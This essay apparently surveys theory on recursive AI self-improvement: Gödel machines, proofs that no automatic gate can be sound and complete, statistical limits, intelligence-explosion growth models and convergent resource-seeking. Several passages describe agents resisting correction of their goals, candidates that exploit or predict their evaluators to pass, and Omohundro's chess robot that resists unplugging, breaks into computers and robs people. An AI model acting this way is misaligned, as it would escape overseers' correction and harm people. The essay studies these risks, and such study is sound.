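The Gödel machine starts with a complete description of itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that something like such a description distinguishes improvement that lasts from improvement that fades, and link it to von Neumann's critical size, below which machines build machines worse than themselves. Von Neumann concluded that a machine able to reproduce itself needs two parts, a body that does the work and a tape that describes the whole. Zhang and colleagues look for the counterpart in a large language model, an AI trained on a great deal of text to produce text.

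They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain its own full text and compute with it. They use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself inside a virtual machine and tries out changes there. They claim that this program can modify itself completely, and that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine under one notion of equivalence, so that Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies to it.

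A system meets the threshold if it can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of what it is improving. Zhang and colleagues think that current language models fall short and have only "quasi-introspection". They say that the models have incomplete access to their own workings and limited depth of computation, and that a model that repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers tends to stop improving them after a few rounds.

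The mathematics shows that a self-describing program can exist, but it does not show that language models fall below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call that claim an architectural assessment that does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They also have no single measure of how close a system is to the threshold. The evidence about stalled loops fits other explanations, including one they give, that models degrade when they train on their own output. An improver also probably does not need to understand itself so fully. An AI that designs a new system from scratch needs to understand the design and the training method, which it could do with little knowledge of how its own network works. Even access to a complete description of itself may not give a program full self-understanding. Yampolskiy warns that understanding a system may take exponentially more intelligence as the system grows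 more complex, in which case a program could become less able to understand itself as it improves.

### A preserved goal can be a bad one

The Gödel machine shows that non-evolutionary RSI is a coherent idea, and the work on realistic agents shows that an ideal reasoner would keep its goal through any number of rewrites. Both models take the goal as an input. A Gödel machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one, and this rule applies equally to good and bad goals. Schmidhuber describes an environment that rewards the machine for repeating one action as fast as possible, forever. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because that software is no longer useful.

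A goal that lasts is also hard to correct. If the designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist a later attempt to replace that function, because the change would be a loss under its current goal. Similarly, if an agent is meant to learn its goal from people and learning changes its utility function, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. The designers would therefore have to get the goal right, or at least build in a willingness to accept correction, before the first rewrite.

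## Proved limits on testing whether a change is an improvement

A Gödel machine accepts only changes it has proved useful. Any other improver has to judge a change by some test, and Mahoney claimed that an agent able to test for greater intelligence would already have that intelligence. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* gives a short proof by contradiction of a related claim, that a program cannot rewrite itself into one that solves problems the original could not. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem but rewrites itself into one that can. Rewriting itself and then running the new program is a method of solving the problem, and the first program carries out all of it. So the first program could solve the problem after all.

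The proof works only if the problems a program "can solve" include every problem it would solve after any number of rewrites. By that definition, a schoolgirl can already do everything she will be able to do as an adult, so improvement is impossible.

Yampolskiy also reports Mahoney's formal definition of recursive self-improvement, in which a goal assigns every output a score. A program is recursively self-improving if it outputs a successor, which outputs another, and so on forever, with each scoring higher than the one before. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n, the same slow growth as in de Blanc's numbered copies. The definition does not require any program to verify that its successor scores higher.

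### A candidate that defeats the gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask what an automatic gate can guarantee. They treat every agent as a program and write J(p) for the true score of program p, meaning the quality that people really want. Nobody may be able to compute J, since an agent's worth can depend on everything it would ever do. The gate V is a program that reads the current agent p and a candidate q, and it must always stop with an answer: V(p, q) = 1 to accept or 0 to reject. Moser and colleagues define two properties:

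- A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, so that V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p).
- A gate is complete if it accepts every improvement, so that J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1.

They prove that no gate has both, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 for a program that stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and let J be 0 for every other program. Let the current agent p output 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q does the following:

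1. It runs the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

The first step requires q to have its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Since the gate always accepts or rejects, it cannot be both sound and complete.

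Mahoney's claim was about the tester's intelligence, which makes no difference here. A gate far more intelligent than anything it judges can still fail, because q only has to run the gate and do the opposite. The proof also works for almost any other score, as long as J depends only on what a program does and at least one program scores higher than another.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof by Moser and colleagues adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, similarly argues that no program can certify exactly which agents have general intelligence, and calls self-improvement schemes that rely on such a certificate "ill-posed".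 Few improvers would need one, because it is enough to know that a successor does better at the tasks that matter. Majumdar also makes a point that is more useful in practice, that "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a mix of tasks. Yampolskiy raises the same difficulty when he asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.

### Searching, tossing coins and keeping the gate secret

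An improver may not need to judge every candidate, since finding one improvement would be enough. Moser and colleagues consider a search procedure that reads the code of the program generating the candidates and must return an improvement whenever the generator's list contains one. This also fails when the generator lists a program q first and then endless copies of p. The program q runs the search, outputs 0 if the search returns q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, it has returned a program no better than p. If it returns a copy of p or nothing, then q was an improvement and the search missed it.

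Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. A deterministic program could run this gate on every possible sequence of tosses, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever that probability is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out.

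Keeping the gate's code secret gives some protection. The bad candidate still exists, but a proposer who cannot see the code has no means of writing that candidate. The protection weakens if the proposer can query the gate or learn from its past verdicts. The theorem also applies to teams in which one AI proposes changes and another reviews them, because a single program can simulate the whole team.

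Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a person, since a person is not a program guaranteed to stop. This exemption may offer little protection in practice, because a candidate that could reliably predict the person's verdict could behave well only when it expected rejection.

### A score that rises while the agent gets worse

Real tests have time limits. Let the bounded score of a program be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. If the number of candidates is fixed and the time to generate each one is limited, a search can run each candidate for T steps and return one that beats the current agent, if any does. The contrary candidate no longer works because it would have to run the search, which takes more than T steps, so it would time out and score 0.

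This restores the guarantee, but only for the bounded score, which is a proxy for the true score. Moser and colleagues prove that every update in a series can raise the bounded score while lowering the true score. Suppose an agent has six tasks, and the bounded score counts those it gets right within ten seconds. The true score also counts those it would get right with more time.

| Version | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
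|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the agent faster at one task and unable to do another. The gate detects only the speedup, because the agent was already too slow to score on the task it loses. For an agent with 2k tasks, k such updates raise its bounded score from 0 to k and lower its true score from 2k to k.

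The drift happens because the test stops too soon, even though it measures the right thing and none of these programs runs the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues chose the updates by hand, so the example proves that such drift can happen but doesn't show that it is likely. A generator that also proposed speeding up one task without changing the others would give the gate a harmless update to accept. Whether the drift is a loss also depends on the user, since someone who needs every answer within ten seconds should prefer version 3.

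A longer time limit exposes the damage, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They do not establish how fast the drift can grow if the proposer adapts to that schedule.

### What this leaves open for ordinary candidates

The impossibility proofs concern the worst case. A sound and complete gate has to be right about every pair of programs, so a single candidate that runs the gate and does the opposite is enough to refute it. Ordinary changes, such as a faster sorting routine, do not behave this way, and the theorems do not establish how often a good gate would misjudge them. Moser and colleagues state that self-improvement remains possible and that people can build useful gates for restricted settings. The halting problem is similar in that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, yet programmers routinely prove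 that particular programs do.

The self-referential construction also fails if candidates cannot depend on the gate in any way. This independence is hard to maintain over many rounds of improvement, because each verdict gives the system evidence about what the gate accepts. The system might then exploit the gate without having its code.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate would require a proof of improvement with each candidate, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that q beats p means proving that p never outputs 1, but p might run forever, and no proof system can prove this for every program that does. This limit differs from the Löbian obstacle, which concerns whether an agent can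 trust its successor's proofs.

### When the evidence runs out

A gate can also fail because it has too few examples to judge by. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its utility on the evidence at hand. They sort the possible changes along five axes:

- Algorithmic changes alter how the agent learns, for example the size of its training steps.
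- Representational changes alter which rules it can express.
- Architectural changes alter how its parts connect.
- Substrate changes alter the machine and memory it runs on.
- Metacognitive changes alter how it selects and approves other changes.

The limit depends on the capacity of the rules the agent can reach. Wang and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the agent labels points on a line as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. With polynomials of degree 9 the capacity is 10, so some such polynomial fits any 10 labelled points, even if the labels came from coin tosses. A perfect fit to those points is therefore no evidence that the polynomial will label the next one correctly. An agent that raises the degree whenever doing so improves its fit can keep fitting its data better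 without predicting new labels any better.

Wang and colleagues prove that learning remains possible if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. Learning is possible in this sense if, for any required accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever source they come from. The bound must apply to all the reachable rules together because an agent that can move among infinitely many families of rules may have unlimited capacity overall, even if each family contains only one rule and so has capacity 0.

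They propose a rule with two gates. One gate caps capacity by admitting only changes that keep the agent within a family of capacity K, fixed in advance. The other requires a clear gain on a separate set of n validation examples:

measured error of new version ≤ measured error of old version − (2ε + τ)

ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here τ is the smallest real gain worth accepting, and δ is the permitted chance that the validation set gives the gate misleading results. The factor of 2 allows both measurements to be off by ε. If K = 100 and δ = 0.05, then 10,000 examples make ε about 0.1, ignoring a constant factor. The gate would then require the error rate to fall by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, it would still require a fall of more than 2 points, so it would reject many small but real improvements.

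With high probability, each change that passes both gates lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many changes the agent can accept. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the limit is 20 changes. To improve further under the same kind of guarantee, the agent needs a larger family and more examples to justify it.

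The guarantee is compatible with the drift in the six-task example because Wang and colleagues define the true error as the average error on new examples from the same source as the validation set, so the test samples exactly the quality that matters. The guarantee no longer applies if the source changes or the agent's actions affect the data. It also requires that the agent cannot weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting them externally, or requiring any change to the gates to preserve the cap, but do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gates.

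An agent that loses this guarantee may still learn well, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that an agent will exceed every cap assumes a utility function that rewards capacity for its own sake.

### Improvement without outside information

Mahoney's rule against new information describes what Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, calls a closed system. An observer outside the system judges the agent but cannot send anything in, so the agent has to learn from some internal stand-in for the observer's judgement. Schaul gives three conditions for mastering any desired capability in this way:

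- The feedback must be informative and must stay aligned with what the observer wants.
- The experience that the agent generates must keep covering everything the observer cares about.
- The agent must have enough computing power and memory.

Schaul argues for these conditions but does not prove them. His example is an agent that writes mathematical proofs. A proof checker inside the system gives it a point for each new theorem it proves, and it accumulates intermediate results. Eventually it might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, without any outside input. Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. In other domains, an agent can use feedback to correct its behaviour but has no way to correct errors in the feedback.

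Schaul is still optimistic. He proposes that an agent play many narrow language games, each with a reliable score, instead of relying on one universal judge. But something must decide which games are worth playing, and Schaul concedes that this choice has no well-defined score if the agent makes it for itself, so the problem of testing recurs in the choice of games.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider what happens with no feedback at all. Suppose a model produces outputs with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R trains only to imitate them. Its average loss is:

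H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the entropy of Q, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how far R is from Q, and is zero only when they are equal. The best successor therefore copies Q exactly, and any departure is an error with no tendency towards improvement. If each generation copies the frequencies in a finite sample of the previous generation's outputs, the outputs also lose variety. With 100 samples per generation, the chance that two random outputs differ falls by an average of 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations.

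A little outside data can prevent this. In a simplified model without sampling error, each generation mixes some outside data with the previous generation's output. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original discrepancy remains after 99 generations, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the discrepancy shrinks only towards half its original size. The outside share can therefore approach zero and still eliminate the discrepancy in the long run, provided that the sum of the shares grows without limit.

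Zenil and colleagues count experiments, measurements and proof checkers as outside information, not only text that people wrote. They accept that a chess program can improve by playing itself, because the rules of chess determine who wins. They require both an independent check and "symbolic model synthesis", which means building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or causal theories. A neural network that does this qualifies, and they cite Fable and Astra as frontier AI systems that already incorporate it. Their result about imitation applies only to a procedure that few developers use in pure form, since even selecting a model's best answers before training on them adds a standard beyond imitation. The result is therefore narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle that the singularity is not near without such synthesis.

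Practice is largely consistent with these limits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them improve a system against a fixed external evaluator. Demonstrated gains are strongest where a formal checker can verify the answers and weakest where a model assesses itself.

### Evolution and friendliness

These limits give no reason to think that self-improvement must be evolutionary. The theorems of Moser and colleagues apply to any automatic test, whoever chose it. If a parent cannot judge every possible child correctly, neither can an automatic test imposed by an outsider, so variation and selection have no advantage here over deliberate redesign. The need for outside information conflicts with one of Mahoney's rules, but an AI can still judge its own successor by designing an experiment, reading the result and deciding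 whether to adopt the change.

The score J could also measure how well an agent's behaviour serves humans, if someone could define that. No automatic gate could then accept every change that makes an agent friendlier and reject all others. But safety depends mainly on soundness, which means never accepting a bad change that may cause harm. Wrongly rejecting a good change only slows progress. A sound but incomplete gate remains possible in principle, but someone would have to state the goal precisely enough for a proof, which Mahoney doubted anyone could do.

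Drift is a more practical threat to friendliness than the self-referential candidate, because it needs no deception and can happen even when the gate works as its designers intended. If the gate measures skill and ignores friendliness, a series of accepted updates can increase skill at the expense of friendliness. Experiments on self-improving agents have measured losses of safety. Stricter gates and wider tests reduce the risk but slow each round of improvement.

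## Growth models of an intelligence explosion

How much a slower round of improvement costs depends on how fast capability would otherwise grow. Equations for this growth are a different kind of formal model from the Gödel machine. They treat an AI's capability as a single number and skip over how the AI decides which changes to make. The simplest is:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is capability, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, c sets the overall pace, and k is how strongly present capability affects further progress. If k = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If k is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. If k is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and capability reaches infinity at a finite time. With c = 1 and a starting capability of 1, the three cases look like this:

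| k | Capability at time 1 | At time 1.9 | At time 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | 40,000 |

The last curve goes to infinity at time 2. People who use such models generally expect some limit to stop the growth before then, and claim only that the curve fits for a while. At time 1, halfway to the singularity, the three curves are within a factor of two of each other, so an observer with noisy measurements might not be able to tell which one applied.

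### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2010, two years after Mahoney's request, Anders Sandberg surveyed models of technological speed-up and also found a notable lack of models of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky took up the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and named the quantity such a model needs, the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is how much mental work an AI gets back when it puts mental work into getting faster computers or better algorithms.

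Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the rest could not sustain the reaction alone. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same 1.0006 new neutrons each, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth rate therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as the gain per cycle.

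He then describes three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. A million units of work would produce about 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would add roughly 0.00001 more. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs join the world economy and speed it up, but growth stays roughly exponential. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI reinvests its gains so quickly and profitably that it leaves the rest of the economy behind.

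Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion partly by pointing to human evolution, which did not need exponentially more time for each new gain in intelligence. He adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or rewrite their brains' algorithms, as an AI could. The evidence from evolution is indirect, because a change that was easy for natural selection to find may be hard for an engineer, and vice versa. Yudkowsky asks each side to state its expected returns precisely enough for historical evidence to refute them. He does not offer an equation of his own.

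### Feedback loops and elasticities

Economists have since supplied such equations. The most careful treatment is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because, as METR explains in its note on the paper, some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. They ask instead when AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning it would keep accelerating with no increase in researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

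Their main tool is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If 1% more fertiliser yields 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3. The exponent k in the first equation is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to capability.

The basic model has two feedback loops. Both start from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train an AI to a given level. In one loop, past discoveries affect how easily researchers make the next ones. In the other, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress sustains itself if:

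(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1

Each effect in this formula is an elasticity. Suppose 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect of past discoveries is 0.3, the total is 0.7 and the growth rate falls. With the other values unchanged, the elasticity of 0.8 would have to rise to 1.4 for the total to reach 1. The elasticities in the loop multiply because a gain has to pass through every link, so if one of them is near zero, the loop's contribution is also close to zero.

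The formula shows a gap in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Progress could slow down even if AI did all AI research, because each discovery could make the next one much harder to find.

The elasticities can also change as AI improves. Research might run short of human judgement, data, or computing power for experiments. AI might also be good at only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using one unit of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Even if that step comes to need no computing power, the total falls from two units to one, so overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Hines posted an equation of the same form to SL4 in 2009, for a system with one part it could modify and one it could not.

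Other loops run through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. These loops can push the total above 1 when the core loop alone does not, but they work more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capability (skill at improving algorithms) from the broad capability that the rest of the economy uses. Only narrow capability appears in the core loop, so AI could become better at AI research at an accelerating rate without a similar acceleration in medicine or management. They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, and expect it mainly in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. Narrow gains could still spread, for instance if an AI optimising a benchmark discovered a far more efficient way to learn.

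### How strong the loops are now

To estimate whether progress is already self-sustaining, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They break the calculation into three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. Keeping up a given pace of progress therefore takes about 1% more effort for each 1% gain in efficiency.
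2. Past models suggest that one more point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency. By the first step, progress can then continue at the same pace only if research effort also rises by about 15%.
3. Progress is therefore self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the actual figure, about 9% per point, from a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic report that its model Claude makes them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would require nearly a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only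 one of the inputs to research. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise, and METR's note says that a substantial acceleration cannot be ruled out.

The conclusion depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year when every stage of training is included. If research effort still only tripled, that estimate would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% figure. A lower estimate of 2.5-fold growth would raise it to about 18%.

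The same uncertainty dominates the calibration in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Most growth models imply that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improved, research would be held back by the tasks left to humans, and if only capability improved, a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

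An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles each of them. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error that extend below 1 for both. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of draws. The share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

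This is compatible with the finding that progress is not yet self-sustaining, because Tadepalli asks what eventually happens if the estimated returns persist. The 49% is not a full probability of an explosion, since his model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds reasons to distrust all such estimates. They come from years when developers were also buying far more computing power, which may have made research look more productive than it was. Most also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and economists have mainly tested growth models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year.

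### Difficulty and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by another route and adds the time that each cycle takes. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in an epidemic is the number of people each patient infects. For AI research it is:

R = χ·a / σ

A small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by a gain a, but only a fraction χ of that gain survives testing, training and deployment in the next system. The same improvement also makes further research harder by an amount σ. The effect of the improvement compounds over successive cycles if the ratio R = χa/σ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. For example, if an improvement could raise productivity by 3%, half of that gain survives, and harder problems lower productivity by 2%, then R = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, so the effect fades.

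The formula does not include the baseline pace of research, so a developer that doubles its staff may progress faster without moving closer to the threshold. A steep rise in test scores is therefore poor evidence of self-sustaining feedback, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary. Even with unlimited research speed, an advantage cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement helps produce the next one. If R = 1.5 and the delay is six months, the advantage takes at least ten months to double.

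Burtsev also assumes that research gets harder without limit as AI approaches the best that current methods allow. In his simulations, artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies halfway to that limit and superintelligence 80% of the way. He varied only the gain:

| Gain a | Highest R reached | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
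| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the gains to illustrate different kinds of growth, so these dates are not forecasts. The table shows that feedback far below the threshold can still save decades, and that strong feedback shortens the interval after AGI much more than the wait before it. In every case R eventually falls below 1 as the remaining problems get harder, though a new method could move the limit and start another burst.

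Developers also learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.6, and each passes on improvements to the other with the same strength. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.2. Competition that makes laboratories work harder but share less could therefore speed up progress while weakening the feedback.

The delay matters even more in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which Toby Ord wrote for the research organisation Forethought. Ord points out that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AIs improve in steps. If each cycle adds the square of present capability, the continuous equation reaches infinity in finite time. The stepwise version goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on, growing far faster than exponentially but remaining finite at every step.

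If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, capability can never reach infinity by a fixed date, no matter how much each cycle adds. The cycles must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total time stays finite. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years. Now twice as fast, they achieve the next doubling in one year, then the next in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Ord thinks such shrinking is unlikely to continue for long. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He expects growth to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

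Ord's analysis also shows the limits of the calibrations. An elasticity above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but a true singularity depends on the whole future course of the curve. The choice of measure also matters. If an AI's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though the AI has only become perfectly reliable at one set of tasks. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report how long their improvement cycles take.

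### Growth curves and goals

None of these growth models has a variable for the AI's goals. If two AIs were equally good at research but only one cared about people, every equation would give them the same curve. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goal system. A growth model therefore cannot show whether an intelligence explosion would be friendly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) does include a policy term that can represent safety constraints, but it describes how policy affects capability and resources and has no term for the AI's goals.

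*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer, with an economic model that represents alignment, roughly how faithfully AI does what people intend, as a number between 0 and 1. Human checking raises this number, and a drift that grows with the gap between what AI does and what people can verify lowers it. If T is the effort spent on checking and d is the strength of the drift, alignment settles at T/(T + d). With T = 0.3 and d = 0.1, it settles at 0.75. If the drift became ten times as strong and checking stayed the same, it would settle at 0.23, and with no checking it would decay towards zero. But the model assumes that AI drifts without explaining why, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular self-improving AI would keep its goals.

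Speed still affects the chance of a good outcome because it determines how long people have to notice and correct a mistake. Ord argues that faster AI research would probably outpace safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AIs cause. These problems could arise without an explosion, since if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

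Faster progress also widens the gap between a leader and its rivals. If capability triples every year, a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival has an AI about 1.3 times as capable. At ten times that pace, the same three months would make its AI nearly 16 times as capable, unless the rival can copy the leader's methods. Whether such a lead would let one AI outrun all others depends on how the rivals respond. The faster pace would also affect correction. In the three months a developer might need to find and repair a fault in an AI's goals, others could build on the faulty AI with as much progress as two and a half years would bring at the original pace. The faulty AI may have designed much of that work itself, and Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.

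## Whether selection among AIs favours those that take resources

Growth models don't show which AIs would end up with most of the world's computing power or what they would want it for. There are two separate arguments that these would be AIs that take resources. The instrumental argument is that an AI with almost any goal, even one without rivals, will seek resources because they help it reach that goal. The selection argument, which Mahoney relies on, is that AIs that acquire resources will multiply while others dwindle, whatever their designers intended. This requires a population of AIs, but none of them has to plan.

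### Resources as a means to any goal

Steve Omohundro argued that a rational AI will have "drives" to preserve its goals, acquire resources, protect itself, copy itself and improve its own algorithms, unless its designers counteract them. On the website of Self-Aware Systems, the company he headed, he illustrates these drives with a robot that values only winning games of chess. The robot tries to stop people from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. It has a reason to break into other people's computers, which could help it play better, and to rob people at cash machines, because money buys chess books, computing time and electricity.

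Omohundro then tries to fix the robot one rule at a time. If its designers give it a revulsion to being within ten feet of a cash machine, it can stay just outside that distance and rob people there. If they teach it that taking things by force is wrong, it can hire someone else to do it. Each rule blocks one way of getting money, but money remains just as useful for chess.

He therefore proposes to counteract the drives themselves. Early systems would place little value on resources outside a fixed pool and a high value on shutting down in specified circumstances. They would also need human approval before modifying themselves. People would use these limited systems to design and test less limited successors. This would be RSI in which people approve each step, at least until they relaxed the last restriction.

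Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn Omohundro's argument into theorems. Their model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At each step, an agent divides its pool of resources among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and chooses the plan with the highest total.

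The theorems concern a region that the agent is indifferent to, meaning that it gives every state of that region the same score. They assume that the region contains a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses plus some extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them.

- If the agent can start the cheap lunch with resources that some optimal plan leaves unused, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
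- If the extra resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- This remains true for an agent that cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference the region's state could make to its score.

For example, suppose an agent values the best outcome elsewhere at 100 points without the region's resources and 130 with them. If what happens in the region can change the agent's total by at most 20 points, the agent will take the resources. If what happens there can change the total by up to 40 points, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will take them.

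Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that these results will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Extra resources never reduce the agent's options, so it takes them unless it has a specific reason not to. They add a toy case in which every region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can destroy any bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives some regions more weight than others.

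If people live in a region of 1,000 bits to which the agent gives no weight, and the other regions contain at least 1,000 zeros, the agent burns at least 999 of the people's bits and uses the energy to make 1s elsewhere. If the agent gives the region some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 there, because with two it could burn one and use the energy to change the other to a 1. People who wanted a particular mixture of 0s and 1s lose it in both cases.

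The physicist Frank Tipler has asserted that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, abundance elsewhere does not protect Earth, because the agent can take resources from both places. It would leave Earth alone only if taking Earth's resources used up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, since a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that much energy in living matter.

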